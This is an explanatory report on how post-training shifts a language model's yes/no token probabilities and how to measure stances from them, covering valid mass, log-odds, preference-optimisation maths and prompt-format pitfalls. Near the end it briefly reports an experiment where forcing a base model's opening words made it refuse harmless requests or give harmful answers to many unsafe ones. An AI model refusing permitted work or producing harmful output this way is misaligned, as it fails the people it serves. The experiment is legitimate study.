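# How post-training changes a language model's yes and no probabilities, and how to read its stances from them

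## What a yes/no probability is, and what post-training is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every piece of text that could come next, the probability that it does. When the text is a yes/no question, such as "Should cities ban cars from their centres?", two of those probabilities are for "yes" and "no". Researchers often read these two numbers as the model's opinion on the question, or as its confidence in an answer. One pass through the network gives the exact numbers, so there is no need to sample hundreds of answers and count them. But the numbers are easy to misread, because post-training changes them in several ways at once. Post-training is the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and nearly every model that people use has gone through it.

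### From text to probabilities

Models do not work on words. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and matches each to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The text then passes through the network's layers, and the last of them produces one number, a logit, for each entry. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and means little alone; only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

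P(t) = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Here s_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives every token a probability above zero and sums to 1. To write text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Users can change the draw with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 make the likely tokens more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. A stance is normally read from the probabilities at temperature 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

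"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens, each with its own logit, so the probability of yes is spread over several spellings. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, ran into this problem when computing the exact probability that open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) give to each whole number when asked for a random one. The spellings with and without a leading space can have very different probabilities, and which is more likely depends on whether the prompt ends at the end of a turn or in the middle of a sentence. A researcher who counts only one spelling gets a wrong number that looks plausible. To avoid this, researchers can fix a list of accepted spellings and add up their probabilities, as *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for testing whether explanations help to predict a model's yes/no answers, does for both words. Below, P(yes) and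 P(no) always mean these sums.

### Valid mass, yes share and log-odds

From these two sums come the three quantities that researchers report:

valid mass = P(yes) + P(no)

yes share = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Valid mass is the total probability on all accepted spellings of the two words at the position where the researcher measures. The rest goes to everything else that might come next, such as "It" (as in "It depends"), "I", a line break, or another question. The literature has no settled name for valid mass. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) uses "probability mass", and Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use "coverage" in *Spectrum Tuning*. Ansari's version is stricter than the one in *ALMANACS*, since it counts an answer only if the model also stops after it. This is essential for numbers, because "1" is also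 the beginning of "17". It matters less for yes and no, but it can still matter because "No" is also the beginning of "No doubt".

The yes share is the fraction of the valid mass that falls on yes, ignoring all other tokens. Log-odds carry the same information on a scale where zero is an even split, positive values favor yes and negative values favor no. If each word has a single spelling, the denominator of the softmax cancels and the log-odds are the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", so a fixed preference for one word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Log-odds also make changes easier to see when the yes share is near 0 or 1. When the share falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the odds fall about tenfold and the log-odds go from −4.6 to −6.9.

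Suppose someone asks the same question of a base model, which has had no post-training, and of the post-trained version of that model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| P(no) | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Everything else | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Valid mass | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Yes share | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | −4.58 |

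Someone who looked only at the yes share would report that the model leaned towards yes and that post-training turned it firmly to no. Perhaps it did. But the base model's 0.60 describes a tenth of its probability. Imagine a different base model with 0.594 on yes, 0.396 on no and 0.01 on everything else. Its yes share is also 0.60 and its log-odds are also 0.41, yet this model was already answering the question in the form asked, and the first one mostly was not. Post-training would have moved 0.89 of the probability onto the two words in one case and none in the other, and neither the yes share nor the log-odds can tell the cases apart. (P(yes) taken alone misleads in the other direction: it slips from 0.06 to 0.01, as if hardly anything had happened.)

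Suppose the base model wrote out in full the longer answers that make up the missing 0.90. If all of them were no, 6% of all its answers would be yes, and if all of them were yes, the figure would be 96%. A yes share of 0.60 is compatible with anything in between, whereas the same reasoning gives a range of 1% to 2% for the post-trained model. This is a good reason to report valid mass first. Ansari does so because it measures whether the model is following the instruction at all. Ansari's main analyses also leave out any case with a valid mass under 0.10, a threshold the invented base model only just meets.

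Even with valid mass set aside, the drop in log-odds from 0.41 to −4.58 could have more than one cause. The post-trained model may favour the word "no" whatever the question (response bias). Its probabilities may have moved towards 0 and 1 in general (sharpening). Or its stance on this question may have changed from yes to no. One question in one wording is not enough to distinguish these causes.

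### What happens in post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, over trillions of tokens. Post-training usually adds several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical order: supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. The training data and intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models are all public.

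Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). The dataset can be small. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*) kept fewer than 100,000 examples from a pool of more than ten million for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters.

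Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains directly on these pairs. Li and colleagues built over 100,000 pairs for DPO. In the pairs meant for safety, the preferred response is a refusal. This matters for yes/no questions because a refusal often starts with neither "yes" nor "no".

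In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as one that verifies a mathematical result. Developers also use this stage to train models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Such models should give their "yes" or "no" after the reasoning, so measuring the probabilities of those words at the start of the turn is too early.

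The chat template is a format that wraps each message in special markers, including one that opens the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's. To measure a post-trained model, a researcher puts the question inside the template and reads the distribution right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researcher can also add a prefill, a few words such as "Answer:" at the start of that turn, so that the answer must come next. Base models usually haven't been trained on these markers, so they need another format. Ansari gave them a prompt with two solved examples that ended on "A:", which already forces an answer at that point. Ansari therefore compared the base models with post-trained models that had a prefill, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of forcing the answer.

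Format can matter a great deal. When Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers in late base training, the resulting models kept producing them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team attributed the drop to 0 mainly to the scoring software failing to find the answers. A yes/no measurement can fail in a similar way, because a marker in the place where "yes" or "no" should be takes probability away from both.

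### Base models that have already seen instructions

Many recent base models have been trained on more than ordinary text, so comparing them with their post-trained versions doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of post-training. Developers now often add a phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls this phase midtraining and describes it as more specialised than pretraining, often with code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. The released "base" model is typically the one produced at the end of midtraining.

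Olmo 3's published recipe shows how much this can involve. Its midtraining mix contains about 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1% come from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, and 5.0% from Flan, a collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. About another 8% are reasoning traces, most of them written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues included this material to prepare the model for post-training.

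Li and colleagues measured the effect of such data. They trained two branches from one checkpoint for 50,000 steps each, identical except that one had 7% instruction data in its training mix. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the branch with instruction data scored 51.21 and the other scored 43.75. The team scores its base models on MMLU by comparing the probabilities they give to the answer options, much as a yes/no measurement does. So instruction data can shift answer probabilities well before anything called post-training begins. Li and colleagues add that public reports rarely state whether a base model was trained on such data.

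Recent base models such as Llama or Mistral may also have been trained on text written by other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule this out, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. The gap between a base model and its post-trained version therefore shows only the effect of what the developer did after the point it labelled "base". If part of the change had already happened by then, the gap will tend to understate the full effect of training on instructions.

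### What counts as a stance

In this report, a stance is the side of a question that a model takes consistently across logically equivalent ways of asking it. Suppose a model puts 0.95 of its valid mass on yes when asked whether eating meat is wrong. If it has a stance, it should put most of its valid mass on no when asked whether eating meat is morally acceptable. If it says yes to both, the 0.95 mostly reflected a preference for the word "yes". Because a stance is defined only by a pattern of answers, a single probability can't establish one, and the term makes no claim about belief or feeling.

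Base models pose an extra difficulty because, as Chan and colleagues argue, their output is a plausible continuation of the text and need not be an attempt at a correct answer. In their example, a textbook prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, and a base model that has learned this pattern may well put the wrong answer after "Answer:". The model's yes share is then an estimate of how such a document would continue. That estimate can also be consistent across wordings, but it is quite different from what people usually mean by taking a side.

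### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on these probabilities often ask whether a model is "calibrated", and they do not all mean the same thing.

Factual calibration, the classic sense of the term, means that a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives reasons to expect this of many base models, but no reason to expect it after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Testing for it requires many questions with known answers, because a single answer given with 70% probability is either right or wrong.

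Behavioural match means the yes share equals the fraction of the model's full sampled answers that are yes. This match can fail, as *My Answer is C* (2024) found in multiple-choice questions, where the first token heavily misrepresents what instruction-tuned models go on to write.

Population match means that the yes share equals the fraction of a named group of people who say yes. Sorensen and colleagues test for something similar by rescaling a model's probabilities over the valid answers and measuring their distance from the distribution of human responses. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) applies the idea to subjective tasks by having a classifier abstain when its probabilities are far from the crowd's.

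*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that confusing factual calibration with population match leads to odd results. Suppose 60 people in 100 answer yes to a question, and a model's yes share is 0.60, which matches them exactly. If we count the majority's answer as correct, then over many such questions the model's favoured answer is right 100% of the time with a confidence of only 60%, so the usual calibration measure rates it as underconfident. Baan and colleagues tested this on real data, in which 100 people had judged how one sentence bears on another. An artificial classifier that reproduced the human votes exactly got a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. A standard correction then cut the trained model's calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes only fell from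 0.26 to 0.22.

Only factual calibration compares the model with a correct answer. Behavioural match compares the model's probabilities with what it writes, so a model can match perfectly and be wrong about everything. Population match depends on which population someone picks, and a yes share that fits one country may not fit another. It can also conflict with factual calibration on a question of fact. If most people in some group believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that matches them must lean towards yes, even though the correct answer is no. The question of whether the state should ban boxing has no answer key, so a yes share of 0.01 cannot be overconfident in the factual sense. It may still be an accurate forecast that the model will write "no" 99 times in 100.

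## Why the training objectives move these probabilities

Each stage of training pushes a quantity, called its objective, up or down, and each objective has its own best values for P(yes) and P(no). Working out those values shows what a yes share can mean after each stage and how a slight preference among the people who judge answers can turn a yes share of 0.60 into 0.01.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

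Pretraining uses cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a context appears 100 times, followed by "yes" 60 times and "no" 40 times. A model that gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40 has an average loss of 0.67. An even split gives 0.69, and raising "yes" to 0.90 gives 0.98, because the model then assigns only 0.10 to "no" in the 40 cases where it follows. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, and theories of factual calibration in base models also start from this property.

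Few long contexts appear more than once in the training data, so the model has to estimate next-token frequencies from similar contexts. On the web, a question such as "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" may be the headline of an article or an item in a questionnaire, and neither continues with "yes" or "no". This is one reason a base model's valid mass can be low.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss, so its minimum is still at the observed frequencies, which now come from the demonstrations. If 95 in 100 demonstrated answers to yes/no questions begin with yes or no, valid mass should move towards 0.95. Valid mass should fall if the demonstrators often open with "It depends". The yes share likewise moves towards the demonstrators' yes share.

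The demonstrators vary a lot between datasets. The datasets used in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) include LIMA and Alpaca-Cleaned. LIMA has 1,000 examples, many of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. Alpaca-Cleaned has 52,000, with responses from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so a model fine-tuned on it learns how often text-davinci-003 answered yes.

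In small datasets, each prompt usually comes with a single response, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. Repeated passes over the data push the model in that direction, and Chatterjee and colleagues made five passes over LIMA. They suspect that giving response tokens full weight in the loss makes a model more likely to memorise response patterns. Full weight gave the best result in only 18 of their 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore cause some sharpening before training with rewards begins.

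### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces imitation with a score, r, from a reward model trained to predict which of two responses raters prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual link between choices and rewards, the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of log-odds it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

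where p is the fraction of raters who prefer response A to response B. The reward gap between two responses is thus the raters' log-odds. A preference of 62% to 38% corresponds to a gap of about 0.5.

Training then raises the average reward of the model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses y that the new model writes, of ln(P_new(y) / P_ref(y)). A large β keeps the model close to the reference. For one question, the objective is

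E_new[r(y)] − β E_new[ln(P_new(y) / P_ref(y))]

To find the best P_new, move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β E_new[ln(P_new(y) / (P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, fixes that and defines

P\*(y) = P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β ln Z − β KL(P_new ‖ P\*). The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when P_new = P\*. At this optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

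A yes/no measurement concerns the first token, so the next step is to add up P\* over all responses that begin with "yes":

P\*(yes) = P_ref(yes) × E_ref[exp(r/β) | yes] / Z

The expectation runs over the ways in which the reference model would continue after "yes". The same holds for "no", and Z cancels in the ratio:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + ln E_ref[exp(r/β) | yes] − ln E_ref[exp(r/β) | no]

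*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for two individual responses, where the shift is the reward gap divided by β.

Because of the exponential, the continuations with the highest rewards dominate these averages. Suppose β = 0.1 and every "no" answer gets a reward of 0.1, while 95% of "yes" answers get 0 and the other 5% get 0.5 because they come with an excellent explanation. The average reward is lower for "yes" (0.025) than for "no" (0.1), but the log-odds of "yes" still rise by 1.1, which takes a yes share from 0.60 to 0.82, because the best explanations all follow a "yes".

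The same calculation applies to every other opening, and therefore to valid mass, the total probability of yes and no. If the reference model's valid mass is 0.10, and answers that open with yes or no earn 0.5 more reward than the rest, valid mass rises to 0.94. If raters preferred a careful "It depends", it would fall instead.

DPO targets the same P\* without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for P\* to get the reward, r(y) = β ln(P\*(y) / P_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model. That model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. This gives a loss on the preference pairs, with β ln(P_new(y) / P_ref(y)) in place of the reward. The log-odds formula therefore also applies to DPO, given plentiful data and full optimisation.

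### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose that supervised fine-tuning left the base model's yes share at 0.60, that β is 0.1, and that all "yes" answers earn one reward and all "no" answers another. The odds of yes start at 1.5. A gap of 0.05 in favour of "no" multiplies them by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the yes share becomes 0.48. A gap of 0.5 multiplies them by exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the yes share becomes 0.01. The Bradley–Terry model translates each gap into a split among raters:

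| Raters who prefer the "no" answer | Reward gap | Change in log-odds | New yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 51% | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| 55% | 0.2 | −2 | 0.17 |
| 62% | 0.5 | −5 | 0.01 |

The optimum's log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the raters' log-odds divided by β, so at β = 0.1 the raters' log-odds are multiplied by ten. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the 51% majority alone would bring the yes share down to 0.01. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the optimum gives that answer 99.9999% of the time if the reference model favors neither answer.

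GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of collapse is the correct solution to the objective, not a fault in the optimisation. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally probable. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

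Raters compare whole answers, so the rewards for "yes" and "no" can differ even if raters have no view on the question. The "no" answers may be politer or better explained. If "no" answers earn 0.1 more reward on every question, the log-odds of "yes" all fall by 1 at β = 0.1, which is a response bias. If the reward is instead higher for whichever answer the reference model already found more probable, the log-odds move further from zero, whether they are positive or negative, which is sharpening. A change of stance requires a reward gap that depends on the content of the question rather than the answer word.

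Whether the amplification is a defect depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model shouldn't assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. Slocum and colleagues add that some disagreement between raters is noise, in which case overweighting the majority works like a majority vote. (In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree 37% of the time.) But the minority who think the state should ban boxing may sincerely disagree with the majority, and a yes share of 0.01 barely reflects their view. Readers also can't infer the size of the majority from the 0.01 without knowing β, since it could come from 62% of raters at β = 0.1 or from 51% at β = 0.01.

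### Where the formula fails

Perfect training would end at P\*, but real runs stop earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues show that following the gradient of the objective amounts to reducing the KL divergence from P\*. A run that stops early should therefore leave the yes share in the last example between 0.60 and 0.01, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Some runs have no KL penalty, so β = 0 and the formula, which divides by β, is undefined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the optimum is then a probability of 1 on the response with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% preference, for which the optimal model always gives the majority's answer. The reference model's lean does not affect this optimum, but what such a run produces in practice depends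 on when it stops.

When β is very small and the network cannot represent P\* exactly, training may concentrate the model's probability on very few valid outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this qualitative prediction for rewards that only separate valid outputs from invalid ones, arguing that putting all the probability on one valid output is easy to learn. Two equally rewarded answers would then no longer keep their original probability ratio.

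Finite data affect DPO in particular. If a dataset contains each pair only once, the preferred response has won 100% of its comparisons. No finite reward gap corresponds to a 100% win rate, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with one-word answers. They used statements that a model has to agree or disagree with, fine-tuned small models on the preferred word, and then ran DPO on one statement at a time. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained probability included "yes" and the spellings with a leading space. A researcher who tracked only "Yes"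 would therefore see a large drop, even though the total probability across all spellings may have fallen much less.

DPO can lower the probability of the answer it trains a model to prefer. When Razin and colleagues used it to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose, although "Yes" was not in the pair. They trace this to the vectors that the model uses to turn its internal state into logits. DPO pushes the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share, including the negative meaning, so the remainder can point towards "Yes".

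### Where reinforcement learning changes the distribution

The formula covers whole responses and does not make clear where in a response the change will appear. Several comparisons from 2026 measured the change token by token. They used mathematics and other reasoning tasks, usually with a reward based on an automatic check of the answer, so applying their results to yes/no opinions is an inference.

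*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The team compared the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position in the trained versions' responses to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The distributions were almost the same at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, even though the second version's training had no KL penalty and raised accuracy from about 8% to about 44%.

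Where the distributions differed, reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible. In over 80% of these cases, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three. If a prompt forces a yes/no answer, both words are probably near the top already, so this kind of reordering could flip the answer. The differences were largest near the start of the response and rose slightly again near the end, where a model that reasons first would give its "yes" or "no".

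Supervised fine-tuning changes the top token at far more positions than reinforcement learning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that the base model's top token stayed on top at 78.9% of positions after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 95.1% after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For ordinary chat, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that the figure was 77.7% for the chat version of Llama 2, and that the tokens that changed most were largely stylistic.

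*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given the same preceding text, the divergence between the base and RL-trained versions of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B peaked within the first two tokens of the response and then stayed small. RL training raised the probability that Olmo would open with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen would open with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58. Forcing the "Okay" opening on the base Olmo model, without further training, raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version.

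The choice of word hardly matters. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining data. When the team replaced it with "chicken" and repeated part of the midtraining, forcing the model to open with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. However, none of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. They applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, with no KL penalty and no supervised fine-tuning first, which is not how developers usually build assistants.

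Researchers who read a stance from the first token are measuring where Wang and colleagues found the largest change. When "Okay" becomes more likely, other tokens must become less likely, and these may include "yes" and "no". Valid mass, the total probability on the valid answers, could then fall even if the model eventually gives the same answer.

Later tokens still matter. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained version's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while forcing only the opening word "Alright" recovered 35%. Sharpening the base model's distribution over whole responses brought no consistent gain on these problems. That fits the formula, because exp(r/β) depends on a response's reward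 and not on how probable the response already was.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) offers a reason why training changes the probability of an opening so much, even when the opening carries little content. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a common opener gains probability whenever the response that follows scores well. In the paper's training runs, the probability of the most likely first token rose steadily.

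Kim and No also compared Gemma4-31B with its instruction-tuned version on school mathematics problems. The tuned version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but when they forced the twentieth most likely token instead, accuracy fell only from 96.66% to 96.63%. The base model's probabilities were less extreme, and the same swap lowered its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. First-token probabilities therefore carried some information about which openings led to correct answers in the base model, but almost none in the tuned model. The comparison does not show which stage of post-training was responsible. Swapping "yes" for "no" would probably matter more than swapping "First" for another opening, because "yes" commits the response to an answer.

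In an experiment closer to a yes/no decision, Wang and colleagues fixed the opening words of the base Olmo model's responses to safe and unsafe requests. When the response began with "I'm sorry", the model refused even harmless requests, such as how to stop a Python process. When it began with "Okay," directly after the prompt, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the unsafe requests, compared with 0.2% when it began with "Okay" after a paragraph break. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but it shows that changing the first few tokens can reverse a decision, even if only the punctuation and spacing change.

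## How much probability falls outside yes and no

When a model gives "yes" and "no" little probability, most of the probability goes to other continuations. Which continuations are likely depends on whether the model has had post-training, and often more on how the prompt ends. It is therefore easy to change the valid mass, the combined probability of "yes" and "no", by accident.

### What comes instead of an answer

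QSTN's *Guide*, a tutorial on running surveys with base models, shows how a base model can continue a question without answering it. Given a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options, Qwen3-0.6B-Base continues with a sentence about the percentages for each option. When the prompt ends in "Answer: (", it continues with "A". Without that cue, a line break, another option or the next survey question would be equally natural.

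Post-trained models usually respond to the request, but they don't always begin with the answer. Ansari found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, which by default reasons before it answers. It gave a probability of 0.99965 to the tag that opens its reasoning and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to a valid answer. When the template closed the reasoning block, the most likely first token was "Sure" at 0.407, followed by "Let" at 0.192 and "I" at 0.071. On contested questions, hedges ("It depends") and refusals ("I'm sorry") also take some of the first-token probability.

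A token outside the offered options is sometimes the better answer. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had open-weight models choose between lettered options in a single pass, with yes/no questions posed as two such options. In the four post-trained models they tested, the letters took at least 99.3% of the probability on average. But when the options did not fit the case described, the most likely token was sometimes "Neither" (nine questions for Gemma 4 12B) or "None" (seven questions for Gemma 4 31B). Normalising over the letters discards these answers and makes one of the options look like the model's choice.

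The model may also be answering a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, the median total probability of the five numbers was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the model answered the quoted question first. In one case its full output was "A" and then, on a new line, "50". Deleting the quoted instruction stopped all three Qwen3 models in the main comparison from answering with a letter. For Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, the most likely next token was often a bare space or a line break, because their chat templates left out the final space.

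### Measuring valid mass

The researcher measures the probabilities at the end of the prompt for a base model, and at the start of the assistant's turn or the end of the prefill for a post-trained one. If the model reasons first, the researcher must either close the reasoning block or wait until the reasoning ends, and the two methods give different measurements. Checking the last characters of the text that reaches the model also helps, since a missing space can ruin the result.

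The next step is to list the spellings to count: "Yes", "yes" and "YES", each with and without a leading space, and the same for no. The researcher should tokenise each one as a continuation of the actual prompt. Some tokenisers split a word on its own into a space marker and the word, so the measured "first token" is only the marker. This error gave Guo and colleagues an apparent option mass of 0.45 for Mistral-7B, when the correct figure was 4 × 10⁻⁶. If several spellings share a first token, it should count only once. In one of the paper's tests, adding up a list with duplicates gave a "probability" of 4.99, compared with 0.997 when each token counted once. Yes and no are fairly safe from overlap with each other, since with a leading space their first tokens differed in all 11 models whose tokenisers the team checked, whereas "(A)" and "(B)" shared a first token in all 11.

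The space after "Answer:" can go at the end of the prompt or at the beginning of the answer token. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compares the two placements on multiple-choice questions and recommends tokenising the space together with the answer. The placement changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

Then the researcher decides whether the answer has to end there. Ansari's strict version multiplies the probability of each spelling by the probability that the model stops afterwards:

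P(answer) = Σ_v [Π_i P(v_i | prompt, v_1 … v_(i−1))] × P(stop | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the spellings v, and the product over the tokens of each spelling. "Stop" covers the end-of-text token, the markers that end a chat turn, and one or two line breaks. The probability of stopping can matter a lot. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked for a number from 1 to 5 and its reply was prefilled with "Answer: ", it gave "3" a probability of 0.797, but it almost never stopped after the "3", so its valid mass was below 0.00005.

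A strict count, which accepts only a one-word "yes" or "no", would give almost no credit to "No, because…", although that is an answer. Counting the opening word is usually better for reading a stance, as long as the researcher also checks that the full answer agrees with it. The strict count is more useful for testing whether the model follows a request to reply with one word.

The researcher should add up P(yes) and P(no) only at this point, then record the sum as the valid mass and divide each probability by it. Software often does the division automatically. In QSTN's example, the four options have probabilities of 0.658, 0.227, 0.054 and 0.061, which add up to 1. These figures show how the options compare, but probably not how much probability they had before normalisation.

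The probability outside yes and no is worth measuring separately for each model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that the spellings of two answer letters received most of the next-token probability in seven of eight models. In the eighth, Qwen3.5-2B, a substantial part went to other tokens.

### Matching the prompts

Geuter and colleagues ran post-trained and base versions of three models with two prompts, one using the chat template and the other in plain text ending in "Answer:". The table gives the average probability on the option letters.

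| Model | Post-trained, chat | Post-trained, plain | Base, chat | Base, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.99% | 69.6% | 0.13% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.5% | 74.4% | not reported | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.9% | 30.1% | not reported | 55.6% |

The measured effect of post-training on valid mass depends on the prompt format, so a figure for it means little without the prompts. When the base and post-trained models each get the format that suits them, post-training seems to raise valid mass from about 60% to nearly 100%. When both get the same plain text, valid mass rises by only 3.5 percentage points for the larger Gemma model and falls by 25.5 points for Qwen. When both get the chat template, the base Gemma model hardly answers, because 99.9% of its probability goes to tokens such as "thought" and "system" that continue the chat markers.

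Normalising would have hidden the failure, because it scales the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 100% even when, as with the base Gemma model, they total only 0.13%. The model's favoured option was correct on 41.1% of a public set of decision questions, compared with 76.6% when the same model was given the plain prompt.

A prefill is the usual way to make a post-trained model answer at the measured position. Guo and colleagues started the model's turn with "Out of 100 such readers, about", followed by a space. This raised the median probability of the five numbers from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.9994 on Qwen3-4B, and to above one half on all nine models they tested. It also improved how well the normalised forecasts of three Qwen3 models separated readers who would answer correctly from those who would not. Their average AUC, which measures this separation and is 0.5 at chance, rose from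 0.49 to 0.62. Even with the prefill, the forecasts' squared error was slightly worse than that of a constant forecast of 50%, so a high valid mass does not make the probabilities accurate.

A prefill also changes the measurement, which now shows how the model divides its probability when it has to answer immediately. A model that refuses a question 99 times in 100 could still have a valid mass near 1 after "Answer:", and the yes share would then describe answers that users almost never see, so it makes sense to report valid mass both with and without the prefill.

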